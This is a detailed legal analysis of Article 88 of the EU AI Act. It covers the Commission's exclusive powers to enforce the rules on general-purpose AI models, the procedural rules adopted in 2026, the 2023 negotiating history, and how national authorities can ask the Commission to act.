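# Article 88 of the EU AI Act: the Commission's exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models

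## What Article 88 says and which powers it gives the Commission

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 88 gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, exclusive power to supervise and enforce the Act's rules for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Member states and the Commission share enforcement of the Act as a whole. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls this a hybrid model. According to Recital 162 of the Act's preamble, the exception for general-purpose models is meant to make the best use of expertise held at EU level. Model providers have had to follow these rules since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later, according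 to an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit.

### Models, systems and providers

The Act regulates AI models separately from AI systems. Article 3 of the consolidated text defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. A chatbot, for example, is a system, and the language model that writes its replies is a model. If another company uses the same model to build a tool for screening job applicants, a national authority will normally supervise the tool, but only the Commission can enforce the rules on the model.

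A provider is a company or body that develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. A company whose AI system integrates a model is a downstream provider, even if it made the model itself.

Providers of models that carry systemic risk have extra duties. The Act uses this term for risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread widely through the products built on them, and can do serious harm to, for example, public health or security. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model falls into this class if it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

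The duties are mostly about documentation unless a model carries systemic risk. Article 53 requires every provider to keep technical documentation of how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk. Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, again with an exception for open-source models. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model (including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against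 intrusion. A provider can show compliance by following a code of practice or by satisfying the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

### Article 88(1), phrase by phrase

Under Article 88(1), the Commission "shall have exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V". Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56) contains the duties just described.

"Exclusive" means that no national authority may bring a case against a model provider, for example for lacking a copyright policy. Providers still draw up their technical documentation partly so that national authorities can obtain it on request, and Article 53 obliges them to cooperate with those authorities as well as with the Commission. But these are also Chapter V duties, so a national authority cannot punish a provider that refuses. It can ask the Commission to step in under Article 88(2).

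Article 88 gives the Commission the power to "supervise and enforce Chapter V", which covers both routine monitoring and punishing violations. That power does not extend to the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, which are outside Chapter V, even when the same company makes both the system and the model.

The Commission must take into account "the procedural guarantees under Article 94" when it uses its powers. Article 94 applies Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's market surveillance law, to model providers with the necessary changes. Legislators wrote Article 18 for sellers of ordinary products. Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for any measure, communicate it without delay, and tell the company which remedies it has and the deadlines for using them. Before taking a measure, the authority must give the company at least 10 working days to be heard.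 In an urgent case it may act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

The second sentence of Article 88(1) requires the Commission to entrust enforcement to the AI Office. Article 3 defines the Office as a function of the Commission and provides that every reference to the Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission, so this is not a delegation to an agency. The Office's staff may run an inquiry, but the Commission makes any resulting decision and imposes any fine, and a company must bring any challenge against the Commission.

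The article preserves the Commission's "powers of organisation", so the Commission can arrange its own departments as it likes. It also preserves the division of competences between the member states and the Union under the EU treaties, which an ordinary regulation could not change anyway. This second reservation makes explicit that Article 88 cannot be used to move into fields that the treaties reserve to the member states, most obviously national security.

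### From monitoring to recall

The Commission's powers become more intrusive as they go on, and most of them have their own trigger.

Under Article 89(1), the AI Office may take the actions it needs to monitor whether providers comply, including whether they keep to a code of practice they have adopted. The Future of Life Institute points out that the Commission promises in its guidelines to concentrate enforcement on monitoring adherence to the code for companies that follow one it has assessed as adequate.

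Article 91 allows the Commission to demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 oblige the provider to keep, plus anything else necessary for assessing compliance. The Commission has to state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what information it wants, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for wrong or misleading answers. The scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs information for its tasks. A provider's lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

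Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself in two situations, provided the AI Office first consults the European AI Board, on which the member states sit. The first is when the Office wants to assess compliance and the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is when it is investigating systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. In that case, it does not have to exhaust its requests for information under Article 91 first. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, and may request access to the model, including its source code, through an API (a programming interface that lets software send queries to the model) or other technical means.

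The last of these powers is to request measures. Article 93 has three limbs, all under the general condition that the measure be "necessary and appropriate":

- The Commission may ask a provider to take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54.
- It may ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only where an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about one.
- It may ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

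It is a little odd that restriction, withdrawal and recall, by far the harshest measures, have no specific trigger, while a request for better safeguards requires an evaluation first. The first limb also omits Article 55, so to enforce the duties on systemic risk the Commission must request safeguards after an evaluation, use the third limb, or fine the provider for the breach. In practice, the general condition and the proportionality that EU courts require of any such decision would have to limit the use of recall.

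The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests information, access or measures. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during the dialogue on measures, the Commission may make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

The Commission cannot search a model provider's offices under these articles, but it can inspect the premises of companies that provide certain AI systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Its preamble restates the Commission's exclusive competence over models, and its provisions deal with the separate competence of the Commission's AI Office over AI systems built on a model from the same corporate group. For those systems, with some exceptions, the Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and impose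 daily penalty payments until a company complies. A company such as OpenAI, which makes both a model and a chatbot, can therefore face inspections over the chatbot that the Commission could not order over the model alone.

### Fines

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently done any of the following: infringed the relevant provisions of the Act; failed to answer an information request, or answered it with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information; failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93; or failed to give access to a model for an evaluation. A provider that refuses a request under Articles 91 to 93 therefore risks a fine.

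The scope of "relevant provisions" is open to argument. The Future of Life Institute thinks it highly plausible that the phrase covers procedural duties as well as the substantive ones in Articles 53 and 55. If so, the Commission could fine a company for failing to appoint an EU representative, or for missing the deadline of at most two weeks to notify the Commission of a model above the compute threshold. This reading seems right because the wording is not restricted to substantive duties, and these procedural duties would otherwise have no penalty of their own.

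The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. For a provider with a turnover of €300 million, 3% is only €9 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 5% of its turnover. The maximum is €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million, so the smaller the provider, the larger the possible fine in proportion to its turnover.

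These are maximum fines, and the Commission must set the actual amount according to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It must also take into account the provider's binding commitments under Article 93 and any commitments in a code of practice. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in the same passage but does not give the Commission the power to impose them on model providers.

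### The procedure, and what the industry wanted changed

The Act left much of the procedure to a further regulation. The Commission opened a draft for comment from 12 March to 9 April 2026, as the law firm CMS reported in *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, published a long list of objections in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). The Commission adopted the final text, Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, on 20 July, and it entered into force on 10 August. Comparing the objections with the adopted text shows that the Commission made some concessions on deadlines and outside experts, and very few on anything else.

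Access to models was among CCIA Europe's largest complaints. The association wanted API access as the preferred method and anything deeper as a last resort. Under Article 2 of the implementing regulation, the Commission may require access to the source code, to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and to the computers that host it. It may also ask to inspect and alter the state of the system while interacting with the model. Access can extend to everything the provider's own employees have, and the list is expressly open-ended. The adopted text does not rank methods of access, but it requires access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. Article 92 of the Act already allows compliance evaluations only after documents have proved insufficient.

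The Commission may also order a provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, presumably so that the company cannot read the test questions and prepare its model for them. CCIA Europe asked the Commission to delete this power, arguing that logs are a basic security tool, that Article 55 requires cybersecurity, and that a controlled testing environment would protect confidentiality just as well. The Commission kept the power, limited to what is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Where an evaluation calls for information in real time, the Commission decides how the provider must send it. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to be required to consult the provider, but under the final text it only "may invite" proposals.

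The association did somewhat better on independent experts. It had complained that providers could not formally object to an appointment. Under Article 3 of the implementing regulation, they may now submit reasoned observations, and the Commission may end an appointment if these "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria, which is a high bar. (The clause cites the wrong paragraph for the observations, which looks like a slip from late redrafting.) Experts must declare their interests and commit to security protocols throughout their appointment, but the same expert may still evaluate competing companies' models. The Commission must consider an expert's previous appointments, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, but it need not treat them as disqualifying. The association also did not get an express duty to delete data when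 the work ends. It opposed drawing experts directly from the scientific panel, without success, but this was really an objection to the Act, since Article 92 expressly permits it.

Formal proceedings begin when the Commission decides to open a case that may end in a fine. The Commission can use its other powers without opening such a case, so an information request or even an evaluation does not mean that a provider faces formal proceedings.

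The Commission can also impose interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets it do so by decision, on a prima facie finding of an infringement, where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. CCIA Europe wanted the paragraph deleted. It argued that the AI Act and the market surveillance law allow such measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot add powers missing from the law it implements. The first claim is too strong, because Article 93 of the Act plainly covers restriction, withdrawal and recall of models. The second is harder to dismiss. The Commission based the regulation on two provisions of the Act, one calling for detailed rules on evaluations and the other for rules on proceedings that may lead to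 a fine. An emergency order made before any proceedings exist does not fit easily under either, and a provider that receives one will probably raise this point first.

As a fallback, the association asked for a right to be heard and a requirement that the risk be "direct and immediate". Article 5(3) contains neither. Article 94 of the Act already guarantees a hearing, if necessary after the order, so the omission of that right matters less than it seems.

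Once proceedings are open, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings before it can impose a fine. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, up from 14 in the draft. CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The Commission may extend the deadline if the provider gives good reasons in time. The reply may not exceed 50 pages in a font of at least 12 points, excluding evidence in annexes. CCIA Europe also asked for a way to waive the page limit, but the adopted rules do not include one.

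The provider can see the Commission's file only after it has received the preliminary findings. It then gets every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets redacted. The unredacted file goes to a small group of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the provider names in advance and who may not share the contents with the provider. In exceptional circumstances the Commission can withhold documents even from this group, and neither the group nor the provider can see the Commission's internal papers. CCIA Europe feared that this arrangement would leak trade secrets. It asked for access on a need-to-know basis and for more time to object when the Commission proposes to disclose something a company considers confidential. The period for objecting is still one week.

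If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case by decision. If a downstream provider's complaint started the case, the Commission hears the complainant first. It can reopen the case later, for instance if the provider breaks its commitments or the systemic risks change significantly. The regulation introduces its list of reasons with "including", so the Commission is not limited to those reasons. The association wanted cases to be reopened only on significant new evidence, but the regulation does not set that limit.

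The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the infringement or, if the infringement continues, from the day it ends. Any investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to an outer limit of ten years. If an infringement ends on 1 March 2027, the Commission would normally have until 1 March 2032. An information request on 1 March 2030 would move the deadline to 1 March 2035, and no later step could move it past 1 March 2037. Time during which the Commission's decision is before the Court of Justice does not count. CCIA Europe had asked for interruptions to pause the period instead of restarting it, a closed list of the steps that interrupt it, and an absolute maximum. The final text includes none of these. Once a fining decision becomes final, the Commission has a separate five years to collect the fine.

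A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union. Article 101 gives the Court unlimited jurisdiction over the amount, so it can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Court also has final authority over how the Act is interpreted. The Commission's guidelines for model providers explain how it intends to enforce the rules, but they are not legally binding.

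## The 2023 negotiations and the choice of a central enforcer

Under the opening positions of all three EU institutions, national authorities would have enforced the AI Act against companies. The idea that the Commission should enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models took shape in October 2023, less than two months before the final deal.

### Four texts compared

| Text | Rules on general-purpose AI | Who would enforce them | EU-level body |
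|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None | National authorities (for AI systems only) | Advisory AI Board, chaired by the Commission |
| Council general approach, December 2022 | General-purpose AI systems that may have high-risk uses | National authorities | Advisory AI Board, chaired by a member state |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Foundation models | National authorities | Independent AI Office that monitors and coordinates |
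| Deal, December 2023 | General-purpose AI models, with extra duties for systemic risk | The Commission, through its AI Office | AI Board stays advisory |

The Commission's proposal focused on uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had no separate rules for the models behind them. The Council, where national ministers sit, adopted its position six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Council added an article on general-purpose systems and left the Commission to adjust the requirements later.

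Parliament went further and voted to regulate the models themselves, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It called them foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Their developers would have had to assess and reduce risks through design and testing, check training data for bias, and give downstream providers the information they needed.

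The European Parliament also wanted an AI Office, but one very different from today's. Its amendments would have made the Office an independent body with its own legal personality. Each national supervisory authority would have had one vote on the management board, and the Commission would have had a seat but no vote. The Office would have monitored foundation models, held regular talks with their developers about compliance and kept a record of large training runs. National authorities would have remained responsible for enforcement, although Parliament suggested considering a full AI agency if this arrangement proved too weak.

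### How exclusive powers entered the text

Parliament and the Council usually settle their differences over a bill in trilogues, which are closed meetings between negotiators from Parliament and from the government that holds the Council's rotating presidency, with the Commission also taking part. The AI Act took five trilogues, from 14 June to 8 December 2023. Spain held the presidency for most of that time and needed a mandate from the member states' ambassadors, so its notes to them are a good record of the proposals under negotiation.

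In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note sent to the ambassadors on 17 October, the presidency wrote that enforcement over foundation models "should take place on EU-level". An AI Office hosted by the Commission would request documents, check compliance with the help of outside auditors and, as a last resort, suspend a model. The outline was broader than the final Act because the Office would also have enforced rules on general-purpose AI systems with very many users and collected complaints from ordinary citizens. The presidency did not say that the Office's powers would be exclusive.

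The negotiators discussed central enforcement on 24 October 2023. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *European trilogue session on EU AI Act concludes with questions remaining* (2023), reported that they had agreed on central supervision of "high-impact" models, but that Parliament's negotiators opposed a fee to fund the AI Office.

Two weeks later, the Spanish presidency proposed giving the Commission exclusive powers. *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), by the law firm Akin, dates the proposal to 7 November, and Digital Watch's *EU Council's Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models* describes the same plan. The Council of the EU's note of 28 November 2023, which has the same title as its October note, contains the draft clause. The clause already gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" and lets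 national authorities ask it for help. Negotiators later added the references to procedural guarantees and to the division of competences under the treaties.

The presidency therefore proposed exclusive powers, but the public record does not show who pressed for them. Officials prepared the October outline "at technical level", without naming its author. The Commission certainly influenced the rules on models. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act update* (2023) reported that the Commission circulated its own compromise on 19 November. The compromise's definition of a general-purpose AI model reappears almost unchanged in the presidency's draft of 28 November. But exclusive powers had been reported before that compromise, and none of these documents attributes the clause to the Commission, to Parliament or to a particular government.

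The November draft helps explain why Article 93 has no specific trigger for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. The draft included these steps among the measures against systemic risk, which required an evaluation first, but the final article lists them separately.

### The dispute over models

The most heated dispute that autumn was over whether the Act should contain binding rules for models at all. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated an unofficial discussion paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). The three governments argued that the risks lie in applications of AI, not in the technology, and opposed both "un-tested norms" for foundation models and a stricter tier for the most powerful ones. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, which are standard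 descriptions of a model's capabilities, limits and results in tests for bias and security. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could create them after an impact assessment if developers repeatedly broke the code and failed to correct the breaches.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, attributed the paper to pressure from European developers such as Aleph Alpha and Mistral, and criticised the plan for having no external check and no sanctions. The criticism about external checks is slightly unfair, because the three governments suggested an "AI governance body" that could check model cards, and wanted suspected violations made public. But that body could not have punished anyone without further legislation, so the criticism about sanctions is right.

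Their paper contains no objection to central oversight. Agence Europe, in *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, even described the proposed governance body as European. This may be why the Commission's exclusive power attracted so little attention. The presidency presented central enforcement as a consequence of having rules on models, and the dispute was about those rules.

Parliament insisted on keeping the rules on general-purpose AI models in the Act. Brando Benifei, one of its two lead negotiators, said on 15 November that leaving the matter to a future AI body and later implementing acts was "not the desired scenario", Agence Europe reported. The ambassadors were still arguing on 1 December, and France was asking for "regulated self-regulation", according to Table.Media's *AI Act dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue* (2023). They nevertheless completed the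 presidency's new mandate that day, and the final trilogue opened on 6 December.

The Council of the EU's note of 26 January 2024 summarises the deal. Parliament got binding duties and a stricter tier. The three governments got two provisions, though the presidency did not describe them as a concession to them. Providers can use codes of practice to show compliance, and the Commission could impose no fines during the first year. The deal set the compute threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 operations, above what Parliament first wanted but a tenth of the 10^26 in the Council's mandate. The November draft would also have put a model in the stricter tier if it had at least 10,000 registered business users. In the deal, the number of business users became only one factor for the Commission to consider when it designates a model.

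### Why centralise?

Recital 162 cites only EU-level expertise and "synergies at Union level" as reasons for central enforcement. The presidency gave more detail in the October note, arguing that foundation models were so complex that it made sense to concentrate expertise. It said an Office inside the Commission could draw on the EU's supercomputing programme and on the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which helps to enforce the EU's platform rules, and would avoid the cost of a new body. The presidency also expected the Office to become an international reference point, since it would be the first body in the world with powers to enforce rules on such models.

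The need for expertise is a strong argument for a central enforcer. Few people can test an advanced model properly, and 27 national authorities would have to compete for them and then repeat much of the same work on the same model. The Commission later made a similar case for supervising some AI systems centrally. According to a Council of the EU document, it estimated that it would need 53 additional posts, while national authorities would need 117 in total. This is only a rough guide, because the Commission was supporting its own proposal and the estimate covers AI systems rather than general-purpose models.

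Another common argument for a single enforcer is that it would interpret the rules consistently. Recital 162 does not include this argument, although Parliament cited avoiding fragmentation as a reason for its own, weaker AI Office. The argument is especially strong for models because providers usually sell the same one in every member state. For example, the Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content. If the French authority accepted a summary and the Dutch authority rejected it, the provider would in practice have to meet the Dutch standard everywhere.

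### Two precedents: the GDPR and the Digital Services Act

The EU had already tried two ways of supervising large technology companies across borders. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. It sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, decides the dispute. Ireland leads many of the largest cases because many American companies have their European headquarters there.

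This procedure is slow, but it lets other authorities correct a lenient one. In the WhatsApp case, the Irish authority proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, but imposed €225 million in 2021 after other authorities objected and the Board ruled. The same system for AI models would probably have made Ireland the lead authority for OpenAI and Anthropic, which serve European customers through Irish subsidiaries, and France the lead authority for Mistral. France had tried to keep these rules out of the Act and would then have had to enforce them against its own national champion.

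The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, was the closer model. It gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the special duties of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the AI Act repeats that phrase. The October outline also drew on the DSA when it suggested 45 million end users as one possible threshold for systems under central enforcement. It modelled its approved outside testers on the DSA's "trusted flaggers", organisations that report illegal content and whose reports platforms must prioritise.

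The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives the Commission less exclusive power than the AI Act does. Under the DSA, the Commission has sole power only over the special duties of the largest platforms, which mainly concern systemic risk. For their ordinary duties, the authority of the country where the platform is established can act as long as the Commission has not opened proceedings over the same infringement. Under the AI Act, national authorities have no such power over providers of general-purpose AI models, even for a small provider's copyright policy.

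### Is the Commission independent enough?

The first objection to making the Commission the enforcer is that it also negotiates trade agreements for the EU, runs industrial programmes and proposes legislation. The largest model providers are American, so the Commission may have to decide whether to fine one while it is negotiating tariffs with the United States. In September 2025, Reuters reported that the Commission had held back a fine against Google over its advertising technology because the trade commissioner objected. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, which suggests that trade concerns can delay enforcement without necessarily stopping it.

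The AI Office's mandate contains a similar conflict. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* places the Office inside the directorate-general for digital policy and makes it subject to that department's annual management plan. The decision tasks the Office with enforcing the AI Act, but also with supporting the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contributing to the EU's competitiveness. The Office's operating funds come from the Digital Europe Programme, which also promotes the uptake of AI. Thierry Breton, who signed the decision, was the commissioner for both the internal market and industrial policy.

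The Office could conceivably have been more autonomous. That January, a draft obtained by Euractiv gave the Office a separate budget line, and its degree of autonomy was still under discussion, as Digital Watch reported in *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement*. The October note had called for a "self-standing organisation", but the only concrete step it mentioned was an online presence.

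The Commission's exclusive power makes these conflicts matter more. A national authority that thinks the Commission is too lenient with a model provider can only ask it to act, whereas under the GDPR other authorities can push a reluctant regulator to act. Downstream providers can complain to the AI Office, but the Act gives ordinary users no equivalent right against model providers. Member states seem to have shared some of these concerns by 2026, when they added limits to the Office's proposed new powers over AI systems, as Agence Europe reported in *Second compromise on revision of AI Act*.

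The courts, which defenders of the design can point to, mostly protect companies from a Commission that does too much, because a provider can challenge fines and other binding decisions. If the Commission does too little, a member state or Parliament could sue it for failure to act. Such a case would be hard to win, because the Act allows the Commission to use most of its powers (it "may" do so) but doesn't require it to.

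A better reply is that national authorities are also political, or at least exposed to pressure from governments that want to protect their companies, as the 2023 dispute showed. Model providers also face other checks, since data protection authorities can still enforce the GDPR against them and copyright holders can sue them in national courts.

The main alternative was an independent EU agency. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which supervises credit rating agencies and can fine them, is a precedent. An agency would have made enforcement more independent of trade policy, but it would have cost more and taken longer to set up. Its powers would also have been limited, because since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958 the EU's Court of Justice has not allowed the institutions to delegate wide policy discretion to outside bodies. An agency could probably have tested models and fined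 providers for missing documents. But withdrawing a model from the whole EU market because of a systemic risk involves much more discretion, and the Commission might have had to keep that decision.

The arguments for central enforcement are stronger than the arguments for making it exclusive. Because expertise is scarce, it makes sense for one well-equipped body to evaluate the most powerful models. But scarce expertise is a weak reason to stop a national authority from acting against a provider that has published no training summary when the Commission has not opened a case. A fallback like the DSA's, which lets national authorities enforce ordinary duties if the Commission has not opened a case, would have covered that situation without requiring 27 teams of model evaluators.

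## How a national authority can get the Commission to act

Suppose that in 2028 a national market surveillance authority, the body that checks AI systems on its country's market, receives complaints about a recruitment tool. A small software company built the tool on a language model rented from a much larger company. The tool reads job applications and ranks the candidates, placing women who have taken time off work below men who have done the same. The authority finds nothing wrong with the software company's own work and begins to suspect that the model is the cause. The example is set in 2028 because the Act's main rules for such tools do not apply yet.

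### What the authority can do alone

The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, which gives the authority strong powers over the tool. Article 74, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the tool's maker to give the authority full access to its documentation and to the data sets used to develop the tool. The authority can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted what it can learn from documents and tests. If the tool breaks the rules, the authority can order the maker to correct it or take it off the market, and can fine the maker.

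The authority does not have to prove which part of the tool is at fault, because the software company that made the tool is responsible for all of it. But the company may be unable to fix a model that it only rents, and other recruitment tools may run on the same model.

The authority can write to the model's provider or, if the provider is based outside the EU, to its EU representative. The representative must keep the model's technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the model reaches the market. It must also cooperate when an authority sends a reasoned request, even if the model is part of someone else's system. If the authority gets no reply, only the Commission can enforce Chapter V against the provider.

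A 2026 amendment may have opened a small gap in the Commission's exclusive power. Article 25(4) requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, added breaches of this duty to the infringements that national authorities can fine. Article 25 is outside Chapter V, and the Act's definition of a provider includes developers of models, so an authority could arguably fine a model provider that refused to sign such an agreement. Nobody can test this reading before December 2027, when Article 25 starts to apply to recruitment tools.

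More fundamentally, a provider does not necessarily breach Chapter V by supplying a biased model. Unless the model carries systemic risk, the authority would probably have to argue that the provider had not told the software company enough about the model's limits. If the provider had openly documented the bias, the Commission might have no infringement to pursue, and the software company would be at fault for using the model anyway.

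### Asking the Commission to use its powers

Article 88(2) allows national authorities to ask the Commission to use its powers over model providers where this is "necessary and proportionate" to help them with their own tasks. The request can cover the powers in the same section of the Act, mainly those to request information, evaluate models and require measures. The power to fine is in a different chapter, so an authority cannot formally request a fine, although the Commission may impose one because of what it learns.

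The request has to arise from the authority's own work. In the recruitment tool example, the authority can easily show this because it has an open investigation and cannot explain the rankings without knowing more about the model. An authority that had merely read in a newspaper that a provider lacked a copyright policy would have a weaker case, since checking copyright policies is not its job. Proportionality probably requires the authority to ask for documents before asking for a recall.

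The Commission does not have to do what the authority asks. Article 88(2) contains no deadline and no duty to act, reply or give reasons. The EU treaties oblige the institutions and the member states to cooperate sincerely, so the Commission would find it hard to justify ignoring a well-argued request, but it can still decline one. When legislators amended the Act in 2026, they gave authorities a right to a reasoned reply about certain AI systems but left Article 88(2) unchanged, which makes it difficult to read the same right into that provision.

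Even if the Commission agrees with the authority, it may not use its formal powers at first. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where these talks are not sufficient. Article 88(2) does not give the authority a right to take part in the talks or to be told how they went.

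If the Commission refuses, the authority has few legal remedies. Its government could sue the Commission for failure to act, but the case would be hard to win. The authority would struggle to sue in its own name, because the Commission would address any decision to the model provider. The authority would probably do better to raise the matter on the AI Board or to persuade authorities in other countries to send requests about the same model. If tools of this kind pose a serious risk in at least two countries, it can also propose a joint investigation with the Commission, though this would cover the tools and not the model.

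### Asking for information about the model

Article 75(3) offers the authority less, but here the AI Office does have a duty to respond. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the authority must meet three conditions:

- It is investigating a high-risk AI system.
- It cannot finish because it lacks certain information about the general-purpose AI model.
- It has made "all appropriate efforts" to get that information.

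The national authority can then send the AI Office a reasoned request. The Office must enforce access to the information and supply it without delay, and within 30 days at most.

In the recruitment case, the authority would first ask the software company for everything it holds on the model, then ask the model's provider, and keep a record of both answers. It could then ask the AI Office for information such as the provider's own tests for bias. If the Office does not already have those tests, it must get them from the provider within the same 30 days, which is not much time if the provider resists.

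The AI Office provides only the information it "considers to be relevant" to whether the high-risk system complies, so the Office, rather than the investigating authority, ultimately decides what the authority needs. The authority must keep the information confidential but can use it to support a request under Article 88(2), which applies "without prejudice" to Article 75(3). An authority that expects resistance should probably request information before it requests action.

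### If one company makes both the model and the tool

Now suppose the model's developer also sells the recruitment tool. Article 75(1), as first adopted, gave the AI Office "powers to monitor and supervise" such a system, with all the powers of a market surveillance authority. The article did not call these powers exclusive, so one could argue that national authorities could act too. But Recital 161 said that supervision "should take place at Union level", which suggested that they could not.

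The Digital Omnibus settled the question on 27 July 2026. Article 75(1) now makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for systems whose developer also made the model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. The Office is also exclusively competent for any AI system that is part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. LinkedIn is one of these platforms, so a recruitment tool built into it would fall to the AI Office no matter who made the model.

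The exceptions from the rule on common developers are:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)";
- systems for the administration of justice.

The exception for police and border authorities has a drafting problem. Article 74(6) deals only with financial institutions, so on a literal reading the exception would never apply to the police. Legislators can hardly have meant that. The problem may never matter, though, because few police forces develop their own general-purpose models.

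None of the exceptions covers recruitment, so the national authority loses its power over the tool's maker and keeps it only over the employers that use the tool. In exchange, it gets a better right to an answer. Under the new Article 75(2a), an authority with "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect an infringement can ask the AI Office to look into the system. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months, it must either announce that it intends to use its powers or explain why it does not. If it goes ahead, it must report major developments and the outcome.

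If different companies make the tool and the model, the authority can order changes to the tool but has no right to a reply about the model. If one company makes both, the authority cannot give that company orders but is entitled to a reply about the tool within four months. That deadline probably does not cover the model, because the reply concerns the AI Office's powers over systems. A careful authority would cite both Article 75(2a) and Article 88(2) in the same letter.

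It can also be hard to tell which situation applies, particularly with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision. A software company might take an agent from the model's provider, give it instructions for screening applicants and sell it under its own name. Whether the two companies count as one developer or two depends on how much the software company added. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that agents complicate the division of responsibility between national authorities and the AI Office and could delay intervention. In *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, the law firm CMS also expects difficult boundary problems where an agent and its model come from the same provider.

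### What works before December 2027

The Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement includes the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Article 75(3) is already in force, but it applies only to investigations of high-risk systems, so for now national authorities have almost no cases in which they can use it.

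The delay will last longer for some tools. A recruitment tool already on the market on 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 also have extra time, generally until 2 August 2027, to comply with their own duties, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

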